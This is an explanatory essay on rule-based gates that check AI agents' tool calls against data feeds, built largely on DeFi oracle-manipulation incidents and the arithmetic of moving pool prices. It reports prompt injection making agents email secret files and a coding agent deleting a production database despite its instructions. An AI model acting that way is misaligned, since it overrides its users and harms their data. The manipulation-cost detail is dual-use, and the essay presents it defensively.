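# Rule-Based Guardrails on AI Actions and the Data Feeds They Depend On

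## How fixed rules check an AI's actions against outside data

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names an operation and gives its arguments (for example, refund $40 for order 1182 to the card on file), and the software runs the operation. Companies that deploy agents have policies about which calls are acceptable, and someone has to decide where to keep those policies.

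Developers can put limits on an AI's actions in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it starts work, or in a gate, a fixed rule that runs as ordinary code outside the model and approves or refuses each proposed action. A gate usually has to look up a fact first, such as an account balance, the status of an order or the price of an asset. A data feed is any source that supplies a fact the gate cannot establish itself. If a feed supplies a false value, the gate can run exactly as written and still approve the wrong action. Decentralised finance (DeFi), which consists of lending and trading services that run as programs on public ledgers, has used rules of this kind to control large sums for years, and its failures are on record.

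### Why developers take rules out of the prompt

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls policies that exist only as instructions to the model "Pretty Please" enforcement. Her example is a coding agent that deleted a production database although its user had clearly told it to change nothing, and no mechanism enforced the instruction. A model may break such an instruction by making a mistake or by continuing a task past the point where a rule should have stopped it. It may also do so because of prompt injection, in which somebody plants text in a document or web page and the model treats it as an order.

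In tests, agents break rules far less often when software enforces them than when a prompt only states them. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, ran an agent on τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. With the policy only in the prompt, 66.3% of the agent's state-changing calls in the airline setting broke the policy (36.8% on a more lenient reading of the rule about customer confirmation), as did 30.8% in the shop. With gates in front of the tools, the figures fell to 2.6% and 6.9%. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested whether instructions planted in a document would make an agent email secret files to an outsider. A prompt forbidding this failed in all five trials, while rules in code stopped it every time.

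Many such violations raise no error. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that in 78% of a cheap model's failures on the airline tasks, the final database was wrong but no tool had raised an error, because the tool had accepted a well-formed request that the policy forbade. Adding four short gates to block violations raised the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%, because the agent could then look for a permitted route.

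One advantage of checking actions with code is that the model cannot override the result. In one of the airline tasks, the simulated customer gives false details to obtain a cancellation that the policy rules out. Agents without gates handled this correctly in at most one of 16 runs, and agents with gates did so in all 16, because the gate checked the booking record, not the customer's story. Some designs keep a model's judgement but let code overrule it. In Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe for developers, a model labels a message safe, but the program changes the verdict to "block" because a simple pattern match finds an email address in it.

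The second advantage is that such ordinary code is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same answer. A developer can test it before release, and an auditor can replay any decision afterwards.

Better models break fewer rules, but fixed checks can still help them. When Reddy and colleagues added the same four gates to GPT-5.2, a much stronger model though no longer a current one, its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. That result comes from a single run with a wide margin of error. When the action is a payment, an operator also wants a bound on violations, which a lower violation rate doesn't provide.

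Gates suit concrete rules ("no refund above the price paid") but are little use for vague ones ("do not flatter the customer"), for which Baracaldo recommends softer methods. They add almost nothing where the tool already checks its own preconditions. They can also block legitimate work. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a strict configuration in which agents had no permission to write anything. This cut the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the success rate on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%.

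### A function of two inputs

Reddy and colleagues define a gate as a pure function, meaning one that changes nothing and consults no model. It takes the name of the tool, the arguments and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". With the tool and its arguments folded into a single proposed action, this becomes:

*g*(*a*, *r*) → approve or refuse

Here *a* is the proposed action, *r* is the reported state (the facts about the world that reach the gate), and *s* is the true state. The rule is meant to give the answer *g*(*a*, *s*), but the software computes *g*(*a*, *r*). The two answers are sure to agree when *r* matches *s* on every fact the rule uses. When *r* differs from *s* on any of those facts, *g* has no means of detecting it.

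Determinism is a property of *g* alone, and it guarantees that the same pair of inputs always produces the same answer. If a false report leads *g* to approve an action once, *g* will approve that action again for as long as the rule and the report stay the same. The consistency that protected the airline from a lying customer would work against the airline if the booking record were wrong.

A formal proof that a gate enforces its policy does not guarantee that the gate's evidence is true. Sankar and colleagues wrote their policies in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, and proved that their gate allows a call only if the call, the evidence about it and the recorded history together satisfy the policy. The theorem covers every possible combination of the three, including those in which the evidence is false. It does not cover the adapter, the software that produces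 the evidence by inspecting the company's systems. Their guarantee about the real world therefore holds only if the observations faithfully reflect the environment and every consequential call passes through the gate.

Palumbo and colleagues use a different rule language and different machinery but arrive at the same two conditions, which they call faithful observation and complete mediation. Their policy relies on the declared meaning of each fact, regardless of how the fact was obtained. This is a sensible division of labour, but it means the proof doesn't cover whether the facts are true. In *VeriGuard* (2025), the policy code passes formal verification before deployment, but at run time a language model reads the agent's data and fills in the verified function's arguments. The model can err or be manipulated, so the *r* it supplies to the function may be wrong.

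False input is easy to confuse with a bad rule, because both produce consistently wrong decisions. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that determinism is not the same as correctness. In the airline experiments, Reddy and colleagues audited a baggage gate that was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals. In a telecoms test, Yu and colleagues' compiler reversed the meaning of a clause about overdue bills, and the resulting rule blocked 47 of 49 legitimate payment requests. The researchers found both faults by comparing the gate's decisions with good runs. When the input is false, there is no such fault to find, because the rule is correct and passes every test.

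False data is a different problem from missing data. The standard engineering response to missing data is to fail closed, which means refusing the action when the needed data is missing, stale or contradictory. A value that is present, recent and well-formed passes these checks even if it is false. Not every system fails closed, either. Sankar and colleagues' gate does so for any fact that is absent or malformed, but if one of Reddy and colleagues' gates crashes, the call goes ahead. Yu and colleagues point out that a rule's phrasing can accidentally determine what happens when data is missing. For example, "block unless the customer has confirmed" blocks the call when the confirmation record is missing, while "block if the fare is non-refundable" lets the call through when the fare record is missing.

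The benchmark results above barely test this problem. On τ²-bench, the simulated database is the true state of the world. The agent's actions change it and the benchmark grades its final state, so a gate that reads it gets accurate data. The experiments therefore measure how much a gate helps when *r* equals *s*. There was a small exception in Sankar and colleagues' tests, where a second model played the part of the screen on which customers confirm a change and sometimes generated confirmations incorrectly. The researchers audited the violations that a reviewing model had flagged with the gate in place, and found that these false confirmations were among the causes.

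### What a gate reads

A shop might let an AI agent issue refunds for lost parcels. A reasonable gate would approve a refund if the order belongs to the customer, the amount is no more than the customer paid, the shop has not already refunded the order, and the courier's delivery database lists the parcel as lost. The gate checks these conditions using three kinds of facts, which differ in how trustworthy they are.

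The fields of the proposed tool call are the safest data for a rule to check, even though the model wrote them. If the call requests $40, the tool will pay $40, so the field is accurate by construction. This holds only for fields that describe the action. A field that describes the world, such as a "reason" set to "parcel never arrived", is a claim that may be false. Some of the airline rules that Palumbo and colleagues wrote depend on the customer's stated reason for cancelling, so they are reliable only if the customer tells the truth. Yu and colleagues exclude one source of such claims by using a gate that accepts facts from tool results and the user's own messages, but never from the agent's assertions, such as a statement that the user has approved a transfer.

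The next group is the system's own records, such as who placed the order, what they paid and whether a refund has already gone out. The shop created these records through its own operations and controls who may alter them, but they can still be wrong because of a bug, a stolen password or a delay. Sankar and colleagues guard against delay by attaching a fingerprint of the relevant state to each snapshot, so that a customer's confirmation of one version of an order cannot authorise a change to another. Identity also belongs in this group. Engineers at the software company Oracle, whose prototype is based on the rule that "an agent never approves its own action", concede that none of their controls matter if someone can fake an identity.

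The courier's entry is an outside fact, which the shop did not observe itself. A driver, or anyone else with access to the courier's system, could have written it. Suppose the entry lists the parcel as lost, but the customer has it. The order is the customer's, the amount is right, there was no earlier refund, and the courier lists the parcel as lost. All four conditions hold, so the gate approves the refund. Anyone who replays the decision from the log will get the same result and find no error.

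Data from an outside source is still outside data when it is stored internally. Many shops would copy the courier's data into their own tables overnight. A gate that reads the copy still relies on the courier's data, even though it appears to be checking an internal record, and that data may be up to a day old.

### Lending by smart contract

A shop that pays out on false courier data has little reason to publish the details. Decentralized finance (DeFi) has the best public record of what happens when the outside data fails.

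A blockchain is a ledger of which many computers each keep a copy. A smart contract is a program stored on such a ledger that executes automatically and can hold or move funds. Every computer in the network repeats every transaction and has to reach the same result, or the copies would no longer match. As ethereum.org's guide *Oracles* explains, this is why a smart contract cannot simply look up a price on a website: two computers that asked a moment apart could get different answers. Instead, a separate service called an oracle fetches the information and writes it to the ledger, where all the computers read the same stored value. The computers then agree on what the oracle reported, but they don't check whether it is true. If someone corrupts the oracle, the contracts execute on bad data. *The oracle problem and the future of DeFi* (2023), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements,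 points out that a centralised oracle also brings trusted parties back into a system meant to do without them.

Lending is where oracles matter most for the present subject. A DeFi borrower deposits one asset as collateral and takes out another. There is no credit check, and the deposit is all that secures the loan. Compound's *Comptroller*, the documentation for one such lender's risk module, describes a gate in nearly the terms used above: at each interaction the module must "approve or deny the transaction". It multiplies each deposit by its price and by a collateral factor, the share of a deposit's reported value that a borrower may take out as a loan. It adds up the results and subtracts what the user already owes:

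room to borrow = sum of (factor × quantity × price) − value of existing debts

Compound lets the factor range from 0 to 90%, with high values for large, heavily traded assets and low ones for small assets. The check uses all three kinds of input. The size of the requested loan comes from the proposal, the deposits, debts and factors come from the ledger, and the price comes from outside, through the oracle. Morpho, another lender, also values collateral by multiplying quantity by oracle price, with only a constant to adjust the units. Compound's error codes include one for a price that the module could not obtain, but none for a wrong price, which the module could hardly detect without a second price for comparison.

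For example, suppose a rule allows loans of up to 50% of the collateral's value, and a borrower deposits 1,000 tokens, each actually worth $1.

| Price that the feed reports | Loan that the rule allows | True value of the collateral | Lender's loss if the borrower never repays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $500 | $1,000 | none |
| $2 | $1,000 | $1,000 | none |
| $10 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| $100 | $50,000 | $1,000 | $49,000 |

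The arithmetic is right in every row, but the loan grows in proportion to the reported price, so a price 100 times too high gives a loan 100 times too large. The 50% factor absorbs some error, since the collateral covers the loan until the reported price exceeds twice the true one. In general, the collateral covers the loan until the ratio of the reported price to the true price exceeds one divided by the factor. At Compound's ceiling of 90%, a price about 11% too high uses up that margin. Lenders set these factors with ordinary market swings in mind, and a false price can be off by more than that.

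A price that is too low instead harms the borrower through liquidation, the automatic sale of collateral when its reported value falls too low. Compound's *Liquidation* describes a newer version of the service, which uses a separate, higher factor for liquidation so that a new loan starts some distance from the threshold. Once a debt exceeds the limit, any user or automated program may trigger liquidation. Suppose a borrower owes $400 against the same 1,000 tokens, and the feed wrongly reports a price of 10 cents each. The collateral then appears to be worth only $100, so the loan is liquidated and the borrower loses tokens worth $1,000 to settle a debt of $400.

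Flash loans also appear repeatedly in the record. A flash loan requires no collateral, but the borrower must repay it within the same blockchain transaction. Aave, a lending service that offers flash loans, charges a fee for them and notes that they have no real-world equivalent. If the borrower doesn't repay, the blockchain cancels the entire transaction, so it is safe to lend to a stranger. A person with very little money can therefore control a great deal of it for an instant. This matters for a gate that reads prices because trading produces prices, unlike a courier's scan. Someone with enough money can change the price itself, and the feed will then report the changed price accurately. One buyer did this at the lender Tectonic in August 2026.

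### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

DeFi is useful beyond finance as an example of fixed rules acting on false data. The rules are often public, so an outsider can read the exact condition that approved a bad loan. They run automatically, without a clerk who might notice that something looks odd. The ledger records the inputs, the decision and the loss, and anyone can inspect them. After a failure, investigators can often establish that the rule worked and identify which fact was false, which is seldom possible from outside a company.

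DeFi is a harsher setting than a shop's refund system. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, writes that blockchain transactions, unlike calls to an ordinary web service, are final, can cause permanent financial loss if mistaken, and take place in an environment that is adversarial by default, since others can see pending transactions and profit by acting first. Many DeFi services also accept anyone, identified only by an account address. A shop knows its customers, can close an account, and can sometimes recover a mistaken payment. It also decides how quickly to act, whereas a flash loan opens and closes within a single transaction. The frequency and size of DeFi losses are therefore a poor guide to how often a refund agent will pay out on a false courier record.

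Secrecy also makes errors in company systems harder to notice. When millions of dollars depend on a price feed, traders watch it around the clock, and some of them make money by spotting errors. Few people outside the courier look at its delivery table, and a refund that the gate approved because of a false entry looks like any other refund in the shop's log.

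## Tectonic, August 2026: an accurate report of a price that one buyer had moved

Tectonic is the largest lender on Cronos, a blockchain closely linked to the exchange Crypto.com. In late August 2026 it held about $122 million in deposits. The assets it accepted as collateral included TONIC, its own governance token, which gives holders a vote on how the service runs. On 30 August somebody drove up the price of TONIC and borrowed almost everything that other users had deposited.

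TONIC was thinly traded. TRM Labs' *Number of Price-Manipulation Attacks Hits All-Time High* (2026) reports about $305,000 of trading in the week before the attack, and only $18,316 on the last day. Yet Tectonic had applied a collateral factor of 20% to the token since February 2022. Tectonic had warned in its documentation that thinly traded assets are easy to manipulate, as The Block's *Crypto.com-linked Cronos network halts after Tectonic exploit estimated at $75 million* (2026) noted on the day of the attack.

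Accounts of the price rise differ because they measure different things. Weilin Li, a researcher quoted by The Block, put it at about 100-fold in 20 minutes. Figures for Tectonic's price feed in *~$23M Lost* (2026), a weekly review by the security firm BlockSec, imply a rise of almost 200-fold in half an hour. Bitquery's *The $120 million Tectonic hack that shut down Cronos* (2026) reports that the market price rose nearly 300-fold. On these figures, the feed lagged behind the market and, if anything, understated the rise.

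With a 20% factor, collateral still covers a loan when the reported price is up to five times the true one, but this rise was far larger. Li traced about 365 trillion TONIC to the attacker's position. At the old price, those tokens were worth a little under $4 million and would have supported loans of less than $800,000. At the feed's final price, they supported loans of about $150 million, which was more than Tectonic had to lend.

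None of these accounts reports a forged message or a broken feed. The reported state *r* matched the true state *s* on the fact that the rule used, because TONIC was trading at about the price in the feed. But the rule used that price as a proxy for how much Tectonic could recover by selling the collateral. The two are close for a heavily traded asset, but they were far apart for TONIC because selling even a small part of 365 trillion tokens would have pushed the price back down.

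A check for suspicious trading might not have helped. Bitquery counted 638 trades from 236 addresses in one TONIC market during the 17 minutes around the manipulation, and the attacker made only three of them. Most of the others came from automated traders reacting to the price movement.

### Why estimates of the loss differ

Early reports of the loss ranged from $6 million to $119.5 million. Cronos published a post-mortem a week later that settles most of the disagreement. The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026) summarises the post-mortem.

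| Amount | What it counts | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| About $6 million | Dollar-linked tokens that reached Ethereum, another blockchain | TRM Labs |
| $8.3 million | All the assets traced to Ethereum | Bitquery |
| $9.19 million | Everything that left Cronos before it stopped | Cronos |
| About $75 million | Funds in the attacker's known wallets | Li |
| $119.5 million | Total outflow from Tectonic's lending pools | An estimate that BlockSec cites |
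| $120.4 million | Everything taken in the final round of borrowing | Cronos and Bitquery |

The widely quoted $75 million is less than the rule released. Bitquery found that this figure matches the dollar-linked tokens sent to one wallet and omits another $44.7 million sent to a smart contract.

The small figures are the amounts still missing after Cronos reversed the theft. Cronos allows at most 100 validators, the operators who produce a blockchain's blocks. They stopped the network 103 minutes after the final borrowing and restarted it that evening from the last block before the attack. This rollback cancelled about $111.2 million of the borrowing. It also erased 1 hour and 54 minutes of other users' transactions and returned the attacker's initial deposit of $5 million.

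Some critics took this reversal of supposedly final transactions as proof that Cronos is not decentralised. White points out in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft* that Crypto.com controls many of the validators. A network with thousands of independent operators could not have agreed so quickly.

The rollback could not recover assets already on Ethereum. Bitquery found that Tectonic's pools had their funds back after the restart, so somebody else probably bore the loss of the missing $9.19 million. The most likely losers are bridges, the services that move assets between blockchains, because they had paid out on Ethereum against deposits that the rollback erased. In September, Cronos was still reconciling accounts with bridges and exchanges.

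### The cost of moving a price and the value it releases

A rule that relies on a market price is safe from this kind of attack only if moving the price costs more than the rule then pays out. Let *C* be everything a buyer must spend or give up to move the price by a certain amount, and *V* the value that the rule releases as a result. The condition is that

*C* > *V*

for every move that a buyer could make. For a lender, *V* is the loan that the collateral formula allows at the moved price, up to the total that the lender has available to lend. *C* depends on how much of the asset other people will sell as the price climbs. In a thin market they offer very little, so a small purchase moves the price a long way.

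The condition failed badly at Tectonic. Bitquery puts the cost of moving the price at $1.4 million. BlockSec's account implies a higher cost, because the loans it lists as paying for TONIC purchases total roughly $5 million. Adding the attacker's $5 million deposit to the higher estimate gives a *C* of about $10 million, against a *V* of $120.4 million. Even on these cautious assumptions, the rule released about 12 times what the manipulation cost. Tectonic also lent the attacker much of the money used to buy TONIC.

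The same condition applies to gates unrelated to markets. For a shop that refunds lost parcels, *C* is the cost of getting a false "lost" entry into the courier's database, and *V* is the total refunds that such entries would release. A bribe too large to be worthwhile for one $40 refund could be profitable across a thousand refunds.

*V* is harder to estimate than it looks from the formula, because several rules may depend on the same price. A developer who compares *C* with the payout of a single rule may therefore set the limit too high. *V* also includes more than loans. According to Li, manipulation of a thinly traded market led to about $36 million of liquidations at the lender Morpho five days before the Tectonic attack.

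### Mango Markets and the question of fraud

Lenders had known about this weakness for years. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to inflate the price of MNGO, the token of the DeFi service Mango Markets, and borrowed about $110 million against the inflated value. He called this a legal trading strategy and later returned $67 million in a settlement, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. Tectonic had begun accepting TONIC eight months before the Mango attack, and it kept the 20% factor afterwards.

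A jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in 2024. On 23 May 2025, Arun Subramanian, a federal judge in New York, vacated the two commodities convictions and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that he found prosecutors had not sufficiently tied the trading to New York and had not proved a false statement, which the wire fraud charge required.

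Prosecutors argued that by pressing the "borrow" button, Eisenberg gave the impression that his collateral was valuable. The judge found that he had not misrepresented it, because "the platform automatically measured the actual value of his collateral". By this reasoning, a person who changes a fact and lets a program measure it has not made a false statement.

Prosecutors have appealed the acquittal. In a filing of 22 December 2025, they argue that "borrow" implies an intention to repay and that Mango's user guide set out the borrower's obligations, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. They also compare Mango's code to the programs banks use to approve loans. There appears to be no ruling yet. Until there is one, an operator should not count on criminal law to deter people from changing the facts that a rule depends on.

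### Venus and Moonwell: two numbers to move

At Tectonic the attacker raised a second number besides the price, and two other lenders had the same weakness in 2026. All three use designs derived from Compound. A user who deposits tokens receives shares in the lender's pool, and the rule values those shares as follows:

value of collateral = shares × exchange rate × price

The exchange rate is the number of tokens that each share represents. The lender calculates it from its own records, mainly the pool's token balance. This calculation was vulnerable because anyone could increase the balance by sending tokens to the pool without making a formal deposit. Such a transfer created no new shares, so every existing share became worth more.

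Venus, a lender on another blockchain, had a supply cap on how much of a thinly traded token called THE it would accept. According to Venus Protocol's *THE Market Incident Post-Mortem* (2026), the software checked the cap only on formal deposits. On 15 March 2026 an attacker used direct transfers to bring the total to 53.2 million tokens, 3.67 times the cap. The exchange rate rose 3.81-fold and the accepted price roughly doubled, so each share counted for more than seven times its earlier value. Venus lent about $14.9 million against the position and ended up with about $2.15 million of unpaid debt. A security audit had identified the gap in 2023, but it was judged at the time to have "no negative side effects" and was not fixed.

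To guard against bad prices, Venus's oracle compared two sources and rejected the price when they disagreed too much. BlockSec's *Weekly Web3 Security Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that the oracle rejected extreme prices for about 37 minutes. The attacker kept buying on several exchanges until the sources agreed on about $0.51, and the oracle then accepted that price. Comparing sources can expose one that is wrong, but here both were reporting real trades.

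The Venus attack also shows a limit of the cost-versus-value condition, because a lender can lose millions even when the attacker makes no visible profit. The attacker spent nine months building the position and borrowed about $9.9 million elsewhere to buy THE. When the buying stopped, the price fell below its starting point, and liquidators sold about 42 million of the attacker's tokens. The post-mortem found no net profit on the ledger, although it suggests the attacker may have made money from bets on the token elsewhere.

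Five months later the same combination worked at Moonwell, a lender on the Base blockchain. On 27 August 2026 an attacker raised the exchange rate for the MAMO token 3.68-fold and its reported price about 40-fold, from roughly 1 cent to 43 cents. Multiplied together, these increases made each share appear about 150 times as valuable. Moonwell had given MAMO a collateral factor of 50%. BlockSec estimates that the attacker borrowed $11 million, of which about $9.1 million remained unpaid after liquidations. Moonwell's supply cap, too, applied only to formal deposits.

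A lender records its own exchange rate, but in these cases outsiders could change it at will. Storing a number internally makes it more reliable only if the system also controls who can change it.

### How common price manipulation is

TRM Labs counted 32 price-manipulation exploits in 2026 up to the end of August, already more than in any previous full year. They made up about one in eight hacks, compared with one in 17 in 2022, but their share of the money stolen stayed flat. TRM Labs ranks Tectonic as this year's second-largest exploit involving manipulated or manufactured collateral, after one at the trading service Drift in April.

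A peer-reviewed study by Tim Hall and Remo Stieger in the *Journal of Financial Crime* seems to point the other way. *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports its main results. Hall and Stieger identified 72 flash-loan attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, which took $1.211 billion. Flaws in the services' own logic accounted for 28% of the losses up to January 2022 and 55% after that, while the share due to manipulated price feeds fell.

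The two findings are compatible, because TRM Labs counts incidents of every kind up to 2026, whereas Hall and Stieger measure money lost in flash-loan attacks up to mid-2024. Shares of the money lost also depend heavily on a few large cases. One attack on a voting system cost $181 million, or 15% of Hall and Stieger's total.

The 2026 attacks may also explain part of the difference. A flash loan lasts for a single transaction, so it cannot hold a price up for the minutes that a slower feed takes to respond. The Tectonic attacker began with $5 million, and the Venus attacker prepared for nine months. If lenders have made their feeds less sensitive to momentary prices, flash-loan users would probably look for logic flaws, while people with capital would keep manipulating prices. Neither source tests this explanation.

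The Venus, Moonwell and Tectonic attacks each combined a moved price with an accounting flaw, so an analyst could classify them under either one. Chowdhary's description of bad price data as a fixable oracle problem is too optimistic for a case like Tectonic, where a feed that followed the market more closely would have reported an even higher price.

### Limits tied to what the market can absorb

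Lowering the collateral factor is a weak defence on its own, because *V* still grows with the price. At the feed's final price, even a 2% factor would have let the Tectonic attacker borrow about $15 million. A supply cap counted in tokens has a similar weakness, because it limits the number of tokens but not their price.

A dollar cap on total borrowing against one asset works better. *V* can never exceed the cap, whatever price the feed reports, and the lender can set the cap below the cost of moving the market. BlockSec recommends strict supply and borrowing caps for thinly traded assets, along with prices that account for how much the market can absorb.

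Such a ceiling need not inconvenience many honest users. TRM Labs found that Tectonic's users posted only $25,997 of TONIC as collateral in August before the attack. At a 20% collateral factor, that supports about $5,200 in loans. A $50,000 ceiling would have allowed nearly ten times that amount.

A cap also has to cover every way an asset can enter the pool. After it was attacked, Venus said it would check the cap whenever the pool's balance increased. BlockSec recommends that lenders exclude unsolicited transfers from the exchange rate, which would stop them from inflating the value of existing shares.

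Lenders need to review these limits because markets change. TONIC had traded $929 million over its 57-month history, an average of almost $4 million a week. In the week before the attack, it traded less than a tenth of that. The 20% factor may have been defensible in 2022, but it stayed in place as trading fell sharply. Venus's post-mortem calls for lenders to match caps and collateral factors to the latest market depth, the amount people can sell without collapsing the price. As a precaution, Venus also cut the collateral factor to zero in eight other markets.

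Reviews can also pick up warning signs unrelated to price. By the day of the Venus attack, one user held 84% of the supply the cap allowed, and Venus has since begun to flag such concentrations automatically. A lender could also adjust its caps automatically, but it would need a reliable measure of market depth, another outside fact that somebody might manipulate. Letting a cap fall immediately but rise only slowly would reduce that risk.

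## Uniswap's time-averaged price: what averaging protects against

A lender that wants to keep its payouts below the cost of moving a market needs to estimate that cost. A short formula gives the estimate for automated exchange pools, a common kind of market. Uniswap, the exchange that made these pools popular, offers a second defence, the time-weighted average price (TWAP), which averages a market's price over a set period and weights each price by how long it held.

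Lenders often read prices from pools because they have few alternatives. *ACon²* (2022), which proposes a way to combine price sources, notes that operators of Chainlink, a large oracle network, have little reason to supply prices for minor coins. Those coins also tend to have the thinnest markets.

### A pool with two reserves

An ordinary exchange matches buyers with sellers. A Uniswap pool holds reserves of two assets and trades with anyone according to a fixed rule. Suppose it holds *x* tokens and *y* dollars (in practice, a second token that tracks the dollar). Ignoring fees, the pool accepts any trade that leaves the product of the reserves unchanged:

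*x* × *y* = *k*

A buyer adds dollars and removes tokens, so each token costs more than the last. The spot price, or the price at one instant, equals *y*/*x*. A pool with 1 million tokens and $1 million has a spot price of $1. If buyers add another $1 million, the product *xy* stays constant, so 500,000 tokens remain in the pool and the spot price rises to $4.

This rule uses no information from outside the pool, but the price stays realistic because traders profit from correcting it. If a token sells for $1 elsewhere and 90 cents in the pool, traders can buy it from the pool and sell it elsewhere until the gap closes, which is called arbitrage. Angeris, Kao and colleagues (2019), in *An analysis of Uniswap markets*, proved that arbitrage leaves a gap no larger than about the pool's fee. With a fee of 0.3%, the pool's price for a $1 token would stay between roughly 99.7 cents and $1.003.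 Angeris and Chitra (2020), in *Improved Price Oracles*, extended the argument to a much wider family of pools, including those with more than two assets.

Both proofs assume a separate market where traders can buy or sell any amount at the true price. Angeris and colleagues therefore recommend Uniswap as a price source only if a sufficiently liquid outside market exists. When the pool is the token's main market, arbitrageurs have no independent price to bring the pool's price back to.

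### What it costs to move the price

To multiply the spot price by *r*, a buyer has to multiply the pool's dollars by √*r*, which divides its tokens by √*r*. The buyer pays in *y*(√*r* − 1) dollars and receives tokens that were worth *y*(1 − 1/√*r*) at the old price. The difference is the buyer's loss:

cost = *y*(√*r* + 1/√*r* − 2)

Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, use this formula as a benchmark for how well a pool resists manipulation. For a pool that holds $1 million on the dollar side, it gives these figures:

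| Price multiplied by | Dollars paid into the pool | Loss, valuing the tokens at the old price |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $49,000 | $2,300 |
| 2 | $414,000 | $121,000 |
| 4 | $1 million | $500,000 |
| 100 | $9 million | $8.1 million |

A designer can compare the last column with what a rule would pay out. Moving a price must cost more than the move releases, a condition Tectonic failed to meet. If this pool were a lender's only price source, a rule that released $50,000 when the price doubled would meet that condition, but one that released $200,000 would not. The cost is proportional to *y*, so a pool with a tenth of the money gives a tenth of the protection.

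For small changes, the cost of moving the price grows with the square of the change, so a 10% rise costs only $2,300. A fall by the same factor costs the same and could liquidate borrowers who are close to their limit. Angeris and colleagues concluded in 2019 that small movements are cheap, and advised that services relying on a pool's price should not be extremely sensitive to them.

The benchmark leaves out fees, which make each trade more expensive but also discourage traders from correcting small price errors. It applies to version 2 of Uniswap and its imitators. In version 3, depositors can concentrate their money in a chosen price range. The pool may therefore be deep at one price and shallow at another, so the designer has to add up the cost over the whole path of the price.

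### When a second pool makes an average weaker

Many tokens trade in several pools, and an oracle can combine the pools' prices. Müller and colleagues compare two ways to do this. The weighted mean averages the prices in proportion to their weights. The weighted median is the first price, in ascending order, at which the running total of the weights reaches half the total weight.

If traders freely arbitrage between the pools, every pool ends up at the same price, so the choice makes no difference and the cost depends only on the total dollars in all the pools. The choice matters when a price can move in one pool and not in the others.

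A mean is harder than a median to distort by a small amount, provided the weights are proportional to the dollars in each pool. A manipulator has to trade in every pool to shift the mean cheaply, whereas the median changes once pools with half the weight have moved. The mean becomes vulnerable to large distortions because the cost of raising one pool's price by another dollar increases only until the price has tripled, then falls. Beyond that point, pushing one pool to an extreme price can cost less than moving them all moderately.

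For example, suppose one pool holds $999,000, another holds $1,000, and an oracle averages their prices, weighted by pool size. Doubling the price in both pools doubles the average and costs about $121,000. But raising the price in the small pool alone about 1,000-fold also doubles the average, and costs only about $30,000. If the oracle ignored the small pool, doubling the average would again cost about $121,000, so in this case the second source makes the average about four times cheaper to manipulate.

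A median weighted by size avoids this problem. Müller and colleagues prove that no other weights make a weighted median more expensive to move, whatever the size of the distortion. They also prove that moving the size-weighted median always requires moving pools that hold at least half the money. For designers who prefer a mean and are mainly concerned about large distortions, they suggest weighting each pool by the square of its reserves. The $1,000 pool would then carry about one millionth of the weight.

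### How a time-weighted average works

The cost formula assumes that the buyer is left holding tokens at the old price. *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Concerns in Solana Smart Contracts* (2025) points out that attackers often try to complete both the purchase and the sale in a single operation, so that no arbitrageur can act in between. The attacker can then sell the tokens back at the raised price, lose little more than the fees, and fund the trades with a flash loan. The pool's depth therefore gives almost no protection to a gate that reads the spot price between the two trades.

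Uniswap's second version addresses this by keeping a running total for each pool. Whenever time passes, the software adds the price multiplied by the number of seconds for which it held. A lender's program reads the total *C* at two times and divides the difference by the time between them:

average price = (*C*₁ − *C*₀) / (*t*₁ − *t*₀)

This is an arithmetic average. Version 3 keeps a running total of the logarithm of the price. The program averages the logarithms and converts the result back into a price, which gives a geometric average.

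The next table shows both 30-minute averages for a token that normally trades at $1 but that someone pushes to $10 for part of the period.

| How long the $10 price lasts | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| Part of one transaction | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 12 seconds (one block on Ethereum) | $1.06 | $1.02 |
| 1 minute | $1.30 | $1.08 |
| 5 minutes | $2.50 | $1.47 |
| 30 minutes | $10.00 | $10.00 |

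Averaging works well against flash loans because all the steps of a transaction share one timestamp. A price that rises and falls back within the transaction has held for zero seconds, so it has zero weight in the average. Hauser (2026) notes in *Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement* that any required delay above zero defeats manipulation within a single block.

A manipulator who leaves the price distorted at the end of a block can't use a flash loan and risks the full loss in the formula, because other traders can sell at the raised price. Averaging also means the manipulator needs a much larger distortion. To double a 30-minute arithmetic average, they would have to raise the price 151-fold for one block. In the $1 million pool, that would cost about $10.4 million, compared with $121,000 to double the spot price. Doubling a geometric average in the same way would require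 raising the price by a factor with 46 digits.

A geometric average protects less against downward distortions than an arithmetic one. If the price drops to 10 cents for five minutes, the arithmetic average falls to 85 cents and the geometric average to 68 cents. A lender worried mainly about overvalued collateral would prefer the geometric average, but its borrowers would be safer from wrongful liquidation with the arithmetic one.

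Gates that read other kinds of facts can use a delay too. A shop can't average a parcel's status, but it could require a "lost" entry to stand for a day before the gate accepts it. That would give the courier a day to correct a false entry, though the delay helps only if somebody is likely to check.

### Makina: a value read at one instant

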